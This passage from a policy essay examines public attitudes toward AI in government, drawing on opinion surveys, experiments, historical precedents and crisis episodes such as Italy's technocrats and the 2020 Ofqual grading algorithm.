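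In König's German findings, general optimism about AI was the best predictor of support for using it in administrative jobs. If that holds in the United States, the public's mood about AI matters most for those jobs. Someone who worries about what AI will do to people's abilities could still want it to process passport applications, but would probably need more persuading.

AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but the public's opinion of it did not obviously improve. In each of those years, about half of Americans surveyed by Pew said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Greater capability may even add to the worry, since a system that can do a minister's job can also take other people's jobs or cause more damage if it fails.

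### Efficiency and the feeling of control

Experiments can show what would change these views, which surveys alone cannot. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether the promise of better service makes AI in government more acceptable. Each of their 1,198 British participants read randomly varied descriptions of three tasks: tax administration, welfare claims and risk assessments for bail. In some versions, humans did the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The rest mentioned the same benefits and one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI worked.

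Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" was 4.14 when humans did the work and about 4.5 when AI did it well.

Adding any of the risks had a much larger effect. The sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level in the human version, even though participants had read about the same benefits. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible pattern they call "failure by success", in which a government wins support with faster service, uses AI more widely, and loses support as people learn what they have given up.

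The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because participants read about each risk as a fact and heard nothing about remedies. A government could, for example, keep trained staff, publish reasons for decisions and offer appeals. Pickering and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which people were more supportive of AI services that were accurate and transparent and offered an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved. But safeguards may not fully restore people's sense of control, since people felt some loss of it even when the description mentioned no risks.

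### An algorithm for a boss

Many technologists expect people to accept AI in government once they get used to it elsewhere. Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested this idea in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, which King’s College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarizes. It ran as follows:

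1. In February 2023, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, completed a survey. Among other questions, it asked whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human to decide matters such as parole, food stamps, visas and the location of police patrols.
2. The workers could then do a further job, which paid either $1 or $3. A few days later, they learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen them for it. In reality, the researchers assigned both the job and the supposed decision-maker at random.
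3. Everyone then did the same work under different labels, rating the tone of eight short comments by experts. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI, some read mostly worried ones, and others read about fashion.
4. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about the same policies again.

Having an algorithm as a boss made no measurable difference to workers' views on AI in government, including their answers to questions about food stamps and police patrols. This was true whether or not they got the better job. Yet workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it, and one who missed out on the better job complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally".

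The expert comments modestly changed workers' views. For example, support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among workers who had read hopeful comments than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read worried comments. Hopeful comments made skeptics more favorable and worried comments made supporters less favorable, so few workers seemed to accept only what they already believed.

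The comments had little effect on opinions about parole and restraining orders. Using AI to punish or restrict individuals was also what workers had liked least at the start.

When the researchers asked which comment was most convincing, 26% of those who had read hopeful comments chose the one about AI's accuracy. Only 6% or 7% chose either of the comments about human weaknesses, such as tiredness and bad moods. Those who had read worried comments most often chose the one about the risk of racial discrimination.

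A single job for a few dollars is a weak test of whether familiarity changes people's views. Years of good or bad decisions from a government's own AI system might affect them more, especially if it decided something important, such as a disability claim. The workers were also unusually used to online work, although their initial views resembled those in national surveys. Only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out a few months before.

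The openness to new information may not last. Democrats and Republicans in the experiment had similar views on AI in government, so nobody had a party line to defend. Margalit has called the chance to build agreement across parties "perhaps only a temporary one". If one party adopted machine officials as a cause, the other party's voters might dismiss evidence they would accept today.

Other kinds of information seem to have less influence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better. The specific consequences that the American workers read about may be more persuasive than the ethical principles that the Belgian participants read about.

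### Whether a better record would change minds

These experiments give some support to the idea that people would accept machines that proved superior. The American workers found accuracy the most persuasive argument for AI. People in the UK and Japan who saw AI as beneficial were much more willing to let it do administrative work.

But a good record would have to be publicized to change public opinion. The workers did not draw conclusions about government from their own dealings with an algorithm, so people may not become more willing to accept machine judges after an AI system handles their appeals well. Published comparisons of error rates might change more minds than millions of satisfactory decisions. They would also give the government a strong reason to present the machine's results favorably, so voters would need independent auditors to check them.

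A good record may also count for less in higher offices. In the British survey, each additional point of agreement on a seven-point scale that AI is beneficial was associated with 0.23 points more support for AI that helps members of parliament, but only 0.08 points more for AI that decides for politicians. Part of this gap could arise because most British respondents rejected AI that decides for politicians so firmly that their answers hardly varied. But the gap was similar in Japan (0.18 against 0.07), where answers to the two questions varied equally. König also cites a German study of decision-making in the European Union, which concluded that people may find AI unacceptable even if it delivers better results.

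In the earlier formula, evidence of accuracy raises people's estimate of the machine's advantage (*A*) but not the value they place on having a human decide (*V*). The American workers' answers suggest that *V* is fairly low for building inspections and higher for parole, though the workers may instead have doubted that AI is accurate enough to judge individuals. The experts' comments included no figures comparing an algorithm's mistakes with a parole board's, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

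Machines that do technical work better could also change what people want from human officials. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway about officials who use AI to support their decisions. Participants tended to think these officials' technical expertise mattered less, and sometimes wanted officials more like themselves. People who react this way might let a machine work out the answer but still insist that someone like them hold the office.

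## Generational change in who is accepted as an officeholder

Today's surveys are a poor guide to what people will accept in fifty years, because expectations about officeholders have changed before. In 1800 no practicing Catholic or Jew could sit in the British parliament, but Britain has since dropped its religious tests. In 1937 only a third of Americans said they would vote for a woman as president, and more than nine in ten now say they would. Whether the requirement that officeholders be human could weaken in the same way depends on what caused these changes and how similar the case of machines is.

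### How a norm can collapse

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect most others to follow it and to think that they should too. Suppose a justice minister privately believes that an AI system would decide benefit appeals better than a tribunal. She may still not propose one if no other country has done so and she thinks her colleagues would be appalled. If most of her colleagues privately agree with her but keep quiet for the same reason, the requirement that officeholders be human survives even though few of them believe in it.

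Other people would insist on human officials regardless of what anyone else thought, for example because they are convinced that only a human has the right to judge. In Bicchieri's terms, this independence makes their view a moral conviction and not a social norm. The more common such convictions are, the less a change in expectations can weaken the requirement that officials be human.

Timur Kuran used his idea of preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. A custom or regime looks secure while people hide their opposition to it. Once a few people speak openly, speaking becomes less risky for the next few, and apparent support can vanish within weeks.

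The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the others join in turn, and all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, only the first person would have rioted, although the two crowds are almost identical. Two countries with the same poll results on machine officials could therefore end up with very different laws.

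### Religious tests for the British parliament

A 1678 law kept Catholics out of Parliament by requiring members of both houses to denounce Catholic doctrine. In 1828 Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic lawyer, won an election in County Clare, Ireland. The prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, had opposed admitting Catholics but feared an uprising in Ireland if O'Connell could not take his seat. In 1829 he got Parliament to pass a law admitting Catholics, although petitions against the change outnumbered those in favor.

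Jews remained excluded from Parliament because members had to swear an oath "on the true faith of a Christian". Voters in the City of London elected the banker Lionel de Rothschild in 1847, but the House of Lords repeatedly blocked changes to the oath, so he could not take his seat until 1858. Charles Bradlaugh, an atheist elected in 1880, had to win his seat several times before the House of Commons let him keep it in 1886. Two years later a new law allowed any member to make a nonreligious affirmation instead of an oath.

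This formal erosion took about sixty years. There were no opinion polls to show how far public attitudes had changed at each step, but the petitions of 1829 suggest that the law sometimes changed before attitudes did. In all three cases, voters forced a decision by electing someone the rules excluded. A machine could hardly force one this way, because a human would have to stand in its place, as happened with the chatbots in Cheyenne and Brighton.

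### A woman as president

The change in American views of women is much better documented. According to Gallup, the share of people willing to vote for a woman as president rose from 33% in 1937 to 48% in 1949. It passed 90% in 1999, peaked at 96% in 2011 and was 93% in 2020. Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates* reports that it was above 90% in January 2024. The 1937 question asked about a woman "qualified in every other respect", which implied that her sex was a disqualification.

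Acceptance also depended on the office. In 1937, 66% of Americans would have let women serve on juries in their state, twice the share who would have voted for a woman as president. A year later, only 37% favored appointing a woman to the Supreme Court.

Willingness to vote for a woman rose unevenly. *A Study of Trends in the Political Role of Women, 1936-1974* (Smith, 1975) found that opposition fell by less than one percentage point a year until 1945, then by more than three points a year until 1949. It hardly changed for the next two decades. Between 1969 and 1974, it fell by more than four points a year, and the share willing to vote for a woman rose from 54% to 78%.

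Smith attributes the first sharp fall to the Second World War, when the share of working-age women in the labor force rose from 25% to 36%. The second coincided with the women's liberation movement. Smith counted 18 magazine articles on feminist subjects in the year to February 1970 and 115 in the following year. Kuran's and Granovetter's theories would predict a sudden fall after years of stability, though the timing does not prove that the movement caused it.

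Women gained office much more slowly. In 1975 they held about 8% of seats in state legislatures and no more than 4% of those in Congress, partly because party leaders expected them to do poorly with voters. Smith quotes John Bailey, a leading Democrat, who thought a party should run a woman only when its position was so bad that it had to try something dramatic.

Minkin's *Americans have grown more skeptical that a woman will be president* (2026) reports a July 2026 Pew survey in which 37% of adults thought the country was unlikely to elect a woman president in their lifetime, up from 26% in 2023. Such expectations still matter because party members who would happily vote for a woman might nominate a man they think has a better chance. Pacific Standard's *A History of Americans’ Willingness to Make a Woman President* mentions that some people may also lie to pollsters about their willingness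 to vote for a woman, to avoid looking prejudiced.

### New voters or changed minds

Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger ones with different views replace them. Firebaugh points out in *Where does social change come from?* that many discussions overlook the second possibility. Researchers can estimate the size of each effect by following generations through repeated surveys.

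Opposition to a woman president fell by about 29 points between 1949 and 1974, and Smith's model explains 21 of those points. Smith attributes only about 4 of the 21 to new generations, including their better education, and the other 17 to a shift across the whole population.

Generational replacement mattered more for some other attitudes. It accounted for about half of the shift toward more equal views of men's and women's roles between 1974 and 1994, according to *The End of the Gender Revolution?* (Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman, 2011). It accounted for about 85% of the change in attitudes to interracial marriage, according to *How common is opinion change* (Vaisey, 2023).

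| Change in American opinion | Share due to new generations |
|---|---|
| Opposition to a woman president, 1949–1974 (Smith) | About 20% |
| Views of gender roles, 1974–1994 (Cotter and colleagues) | About 50% |
| Attitudes to interracial marriage (Vaisey) | About 85% |

The methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, applied the same method to 283 attitudes, behaviors and other characteristics that American surveys tracked between 1972 and 2018. For 195 of them, differences between generations were larger than changes within generations. Approval of same-sex marriage changed the most overall of any opinion, with the differences between generations and the changes within them about equal.

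One reason acceptance changes across generations may be that most people's views change little in adulthood. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* examines 183 attitudes and behaviors in surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results fit somewhat better with the idea that people settle into their views early in life than with the idea that they keep updating them. Opinion sometimes changes rapidly, as it did between 1969 and 1974, but this seems to be the exception.

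Few people have had reason to form firm views on machine officials, so a campaign, a well-known success or a scandal could change many minds at once.

### The arithmetic of replacement

An invented example shows how slow replacement is. Suppose that 38% of voters accept machine officials, and that each year 1.5% of the electorate leaves and the same number of new voters joins. Among the new voters 60% accept machine officials, compared with 20% of those leaving. If nobody else changes their mind, then

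yearly rise = 1.5% × (60 − 20) = 0.6 percentage points.

At that rate, acceptance would reach 50% after 20 years. But the rise would slow, because the voters leaving the electorate would increasingly come from more accepting generations.

The result depends heavily on how many new voters accept machine officials. If only 40% did, acceptance would rise by 0.3 points a year at first and would never reach a majority through replacement alone, because the whole electorate would eventually consist of generations in which 40% accept them.

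Changes of mind could easily outweigh generational replacement. If 2% of the 62% who object came to accept machine officials each year, acceptance would rise by about 1.2 points, twice as much as from replacement. The two together would produce a majority in less than seven years. But if 1.6% of those who accept machine officials turned against them each year, that would cancel out the effect of replacement.

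### Age and support for AI in government

Younger people seem more willing to give AI political power. In IE University's 2021 survey, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a fall 2025 poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. Forty-one percent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most policy decisions, and 49% opposed it. Support was 48% among those aged 18 to 24, 53% at 25 to 29, 36% at 30 to 34, and 27% at 35 to 39.

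These figures probably overstate young people's enthusiasm. The question opened with advances in AI and many Americans' unhappiness with officials and politicians, and respondents had to suppose that AI would continue to improve. Nearly as many supported letting AI determine people's constitutional rights (36%) or control the world's largest militaries (35%), so some may have been expressing frustration or agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and one of its directors presented the results as a warning about a dangerous trend. The poll included nobody over 39, so it cannot show how much younger people's views differ from those of older people.

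The academic surveys in the UK and Japan found a smaller age difference. Pickering and colleagues' results imply that a 20-year-old would score roughly half a point higher than an otherwise similar 70-year-old on the five-point scale of support for letting AI decide for politicians. Average support in Britain was so low that most young Britons evidently rejected the idea too. Age made no clear difference in the UK to support for AI that merely helps members of parliament, once the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI.

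In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to damage people's creativity and relationships. If these worries grow, young people could become the group most opposed to AI officials.

### Why an age gap may not last

A gap between young and old in one survey could have several causes. Vaisey distinguishes the effects of growing older, current events, and experiences that a generation shared early in life. Only the last would steadily raise acceptance as generations replace one another. If 25-year-olds like the idea of AI lawmakers because they have not yet dealt much with government, they may lose interest by 40, and the next group of 25-year-olds will take their place without changing overall support. These effects are hard to separate even with decades of data, because a person's birth year and the survey date together determine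 their age.

In Smith's figures, the generation gap in opposition to a woman president reversed between 1949 and 1958. In 1949, 32% of the youngest generation were opposed, compared with 53% of the oldest. By 1958, opposition had risen to 46% in the younger generation and fallen to 41% in the oldest. The 1949 figure for the youngest generation comes from only 133 people, and more of that generation had reached adulthood by 1958, but the reversal is too large for chance to explain easily. A prediction of steady progress based on the 1949 gap would have been wrong for the next twenty years.

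Younger people are not always the first to accept new kinds of officeholders. In an October 2026 poll of 815 women voters for American University's Women & Politics Institute, 32% of women aged 18 to 34 said they were not open to voting for a qualified woman as president, compared with about 20% of older women (Gender on the Ballot, *She Votes*, 2026). The age groups were small, but Gender on the Ballot's *She Leads* also found in 2025 that younger voters of both sexes were the least open to electing a woman.

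Political differences could also come to matter more than age if either party took up machine officials as a cause. In the Rasmussen poll, 55% of conservatives under 40 supported AI control of policy, compared with 28% of liberals.

### Whether machines are a similar case

Catholics, Jews and women gained access to offices that other citizens could already hold. They were subject to the same laws as everyone else and could say that excluding them treated them as inferior. Smith argues that the women's movement succeeded by making Americans face the contradiction between their belief in political equality and their acceptance of discrimination. Excluding a machine involves no such contradiction unless the machine has interests of its own that the exclusion harms. On the social-equality argument, a belief in equality could even be a reason to exclude machines.

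The excluded groups also campaigned for themselves. The case for machine officials would mostly come from governments that want to save money, companies that want to sell systems, and citizens who want better decisions. People would probably be more suspicious of the governments and companies than of a neighbor asking for equal treatment.

Evidence of competence may carry over better. If Smith is right about the war, seeing women do jobs that men had done helped persuade people that a woman could be president. Watching machines do officials' work well for years might similarly remove doubts about their ability. But such doubts were one of the main grounds for excluding women, and little of the case against women was left once the doubts faded, whereas the intrinsic objections to machines would remain even if people accepted that machines could do the job.

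Automated tax notices and pension formulas may therefore be closer precedents than the admission of women or Catholics to office. People accepted them without regarding a computer as a fellow citizen, because the computer took over a task and nobody proposed it for office. A generation used to such systems might let machines decide its taxes and benefit appeals but still expect its president to be human.

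## Crisis and the handing over of public decisions

Generational replacement could take decades to produce a majority in favor of machine officials, but a crisis can change who holds power much faster. In November 2011, during a financial crisis, a cabinet of unelected experts replaced Italy's elected government in four days. If frightened people accept rulers they would normally refuse, machines might first gain real public power in an emergency.

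### The ratchet argument

The argument that crises weaken procedural norms has four steps:

1. Urgency makes results matter more than procedure. A health minister with a week to distribute a scarce vaccine has little time for consultations.
2. The crisis discredits the people in charge, who failed to prevent it or seem unable to end it.
3. The government suspends normal review, for example by ruling by decree.
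4. Some of the new arrangements outlast the emergency.

The economic historian Robert Higgs is best known for the fourth step. He argues that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to its former size, so it ratchets up with each crisis. Higgs (2009) explains in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that some emergency agencies stay open, some emergency laws stay in force, and courts treat their crisis rulings as precedents. Above all, people come to expect different things from government. Higgs attributes much of this to opportunists inside and outside the state who use the emergency to pursue their own goals. A company selling AI systems could be such an opportunist, and so could a minister who had long wanted fewer judges.

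The Cato Institute's *Covid Leviathan* cites a 2001 law authorizing military force after the September 11 attacks, which presidents were still using nearly two decades later, and the New Deal agencies that outlived the Great Depression. Cato and Higgs both favor small government, however, and an emergency measure may survive because it works. Federal deposit insurance, which dates from 1933, still protects ordinary savers. Not every crisis has lasting effects, either. The F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University notes that, in Higgs's theory, the ideas people hold at the time can also restrain the government.

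### Unelected experts in Italy

Italy's president appoints the prime minister, who need not have won an election, but parliament must approve the government in a vote of confidence. The European Policy Centre's *Italy's technocratic anomaly* lists four technocrats (experts without a party career) who became prime minister in troubled times. The first was Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, a former central banker who took office in 1993 amid a currency crisis, corruption and Mafia terrorism.

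The economist Mario Monti became Italy's prime minister on November 16, 2011, four days after Silvio Berlusconi resigned. None of Monti's ministers came from a political party, yet about 90% of the members of parliament voted for his government. *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans, 2021) found that Monti and Mario Draghi, who took office in 2021, were more popular at the start of their terms than any other Italian prime minister since 1991. Even among supporters of parties that opposed Monti's government, more voters trusted it than distrusted it.

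That popularity faded after December 2011, when Monti presented a package that raised the retirement age and a property tax. By March 2012, fewer than half of Italians trusted him. Garzia and Karremans blame the austerity rather than the fact that experts imposed it. Berlusconi's party withdrew its support a year after the package, which led to an election in February 2013. Monti's new party won about 10% of the vote and soon vanished, according to GIS Reports' *What can be expected from the Draghi government*.

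Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had an easier task. His government had more than €200 billion in European recovery funds to spend, and parties that had stayed out of Monti's cabinet took 15 of the 23 ministries in Draghi's. But at the next election, in September 2022, Brothers of Italy, the main party that had opposed him, won the largest share of the vote, and its leader, Giorgia Meloni, became prime minister.

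Italy's parties did not take back every ministerial post. In *The Rise of Technocratic Ministers in Italy*, Castaldo and Verzichelli (2025) found that ministers with relevant expertise but no strong party link made up 9.4% of ministers between 2001 and 2008, 21.2% between 2013 and 2020, and 25% in Meloni's cabinet. The share seems to have risen without falling back, though the last figure represents only six people. Castaldo and Verzichelli think the crises mattered partly because Italy's parties were already in decline, so the number of experts might have grown anyway.

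Italy shows that people will accept unelected rulers in a crisis. It does not show that they will give up democratic authorization, because parliament approved both governments and could dismiss them at any time.

### What the pandemic changed in Spain

*Pandemics meet democracy* (Amat, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's views in Spain during and after the Covid-19 crisis. It used eight online surveys between January 2020, just before the outbreak reached Europe, and January 2024. Each survey covered between 773 and 2,198 people, many of whom answered several times, so the researchers could measure how individuals' views changed.

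Three questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, asked about the role of expertise in politics.

| View | Average, January 2020 | Change by March 2020 | Change by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would vote for a party that manages well over one that shares my ideas | 4.58 | +0.45 | +0.41 |
| Politicians should tackle problems from a technical point of view | 4.99 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Experts, not politicians, should decide policies | 4.73 | +0.29 | +0.17 |

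After four years, the second view had almost returned to its starting level, and support for letting experts decide had lost about 40% of its gain. The most durable change was a preference for competent parties, which is a reason to elect better politicians rather than replace them. The share of people who ranked competence as a politician's most important quality rose from about 15% to 22% in March 2020, while the share who chose honesty fell from 55% to 45%. Most of that shift remained in 2024.

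From March 2020, the surveys also included an experiment in which respondents rated, from 0 to 10, whether drastic measures were necessary against a threat even if they limited individual freedom. The threat varied randomly between the coronavirus, climate change and international terrorism. In March 2020, the average was 8.2 for the coronavirus, 6.1 for climate change and 5.5 for terrorism. By January 2024, the coronavirus average had fallen to 4.5, slightly below the other two. Agreement that people needed to unite around a strong leader against the virus fell from 7.8 to 5.7.

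Amat and colleagues conclude that people learned to value expertise more but accepted limits on freedom only while the danger lasted. The data fit that conclusion, but with only one survey from before the pandemic, they cannot rule out that the preference for expertise was already growing. The questions were also about human experts, and König's German results suggest that support for them does not carry over to AI politicians.

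Some evidence supports the claim that crises discredit incumbents. Revista IDEES's *Pandèmia, salut i democràcia* reports that political trust fell significantly among the Spaniards most exposed to the pandemic.

### The algorithm that graded England's students

The pandemic also led the British government to let an algorithm decide school grades that mattered greatly to hundreds of thousands of families. On March 18, 2020, the government canceled that summer's school exams in England, including A-levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose among applicants. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to find another way to award grades and to keep them broadly in line with previous years.

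Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers were optimistic. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), their grades would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out. Research suggested that teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual built its model on the rankings:

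1. For each school and subject, the model started with the grades that students had achieved in recent years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It moved the grade boundaries so that national results matched a national prediction, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

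The second step used the formula

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *P* is the share of this year's students who should get a particular grade or better, and *c* is the share of the school's past students who did. The shares *p* and *q* are predictions for the past and current students respectively, based on how students with the same earlier results usually do nationally. The value *r* is the proportion of students with earlier results on record, taken from whichever of the two groups has the lower proportion, so the adjustment is smaller if many students' earlier results are missing.

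In an invented example, a class has 10 students. Over the past three years, the school's 30 students in the subject got 3 As, 6 Bs, 12 Cs, 6 Ds and 3 Es. This year's students have earlier results similar to theirs, so *q* equals *p* and the model gives the class 1 A, 2 Bs, 4 Cs, 2 Ds and 1 E. The example leaves out the fourth step for simplicity.

| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Model's grade |
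|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 and 3 | B | B |
| 4 | B | C |
| 5 to 7 | C | C |
| 8 | C | D |
| 9 | D | D |
| 10 | D | E |

Four of the ten students get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. The best student misses an A* because nobody at the school has got one in the past three years, and the weakest gets an E because one in ten past students did. If the class had stronger earlier results, and the national data predicted a B or better for 40% of this class and 30% of past students, *P* for a B or better would rise from 30% to 40% and the fourth student would keep the B.

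The model did not set grades for very small classes. Ofqual calculated the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the number of current and past students. If it was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. As it rose from 5 to 15, the model gave those grades less and less weight. For 10 current and 30 past students the mean is 15, so the teachers' grades have no weight. For 3 current and 9 past students it is 4.5, so every student keeps the teacher's grade. Ofqual's report defends this rule on the grounds that statistics are unreliable for so few people, but it let small classes benefit from their teachers' optimism.

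About 40% of A-level results came out lower than the teachers' grades, according to BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs*. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Most of the reductions were therefore by a single grade, though that can be enough to lose someone a university place. In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, but the comparison depended on teachers having ranked their students correctly.

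On August 17, four days after students received their A-level results, Ofqual withdrew the model's grades. Each student would now get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologized and said that the approach had caused "real anguish and damaged public confidence". He added that appeals would have burdened teachers and left students uncertain. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that Scotland had abandoned its own calculated grades on August 11 and that Wales did so shortly before England.

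The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* later examined the grading models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and found that none had won public confidence. Many people believed that the grades disadvantaged poorer students. The regulators' analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened, but this did little to reassure students whose grades depended on how others at their school had performed. Few people had checked individual results before their release, because the regulators expected appeals to correct mistakes.

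Students had an obvious reason to prefer the higher grades, so the episode does not prove that people reject algorithms as such. Ordinary exams also rely on statistics to set grade boundaries, and the public accepts them, perhaps because they are familiar. But the failure made ministers warier. When the government canceled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

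### Crises without an end date

Governments may also offer machines as a remedy for long-standing problems. Rama presented Diella as an answer to corruption in public contracts, and a country with overloaded courts might let an AI system decide small claims. In such cases, the public has already lost trust in the human officials. People may then compare the machine with the officials they have rather than with the honest, well-staffed institution they would prefer.

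A slow crisis also has no obvious end. Suppose a court receives 12,000 claims a year, its judges can decide only 10,000, and 10,000 old claims are waiting. An AI system that decides 4,000 claims a year would reduce the backlog by 2,000 a year and clear it in five years. But if the government then switched the system off, the backlog would start growing by 2,000 a year again. The government could end the emergency permanently only by hiring more judges or reducing the number of claims, and it would have little reason to do either while the system was working.

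### When emergency powers last

Emergency measures are more likely to last if ending them requires a new decision. The 2001 US law authorizing military force has no expiry date, so presidents can use it until Congress repeals it. Monti's government in Italy, in contrast, needed parliament's continuing support, and an election was due by 2013.

A measure is also easier to reverse when a replacement is ready. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, and Italy's parties were waiting to return to government. If a court had dismissed its judges because an AI system did their work, a vote to remove the system would leave nobody to hear cases.

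The way a measure does harm also affects whether it is reversed. Students across England learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately over several years, and many assumed that the computer was right. Reversing the exam decision was also unusually easy because it lowered no student's grade. Switching off a benefits system that overpaid some people would leave them worse off, and they would probably fight to keep the system.

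An emergency law that gave a machine public power could therefore include an expiry date, keep enough human staff to take over, and require the government to publish errors as they were found. Parliament could still renew the power, and if the machine had performed well, the Spanish evidence suggests that people might remember its competence long after the danger had passed. Parliament might be right to keep the arrangement, just as many legislatures have chosen to keep central banks independent. But outperforming exhausted officials in an emergency does not show that a machine would outperform a properly staffed office in normal times, so parliament should compare the two under normal conditions before making the power permanent.
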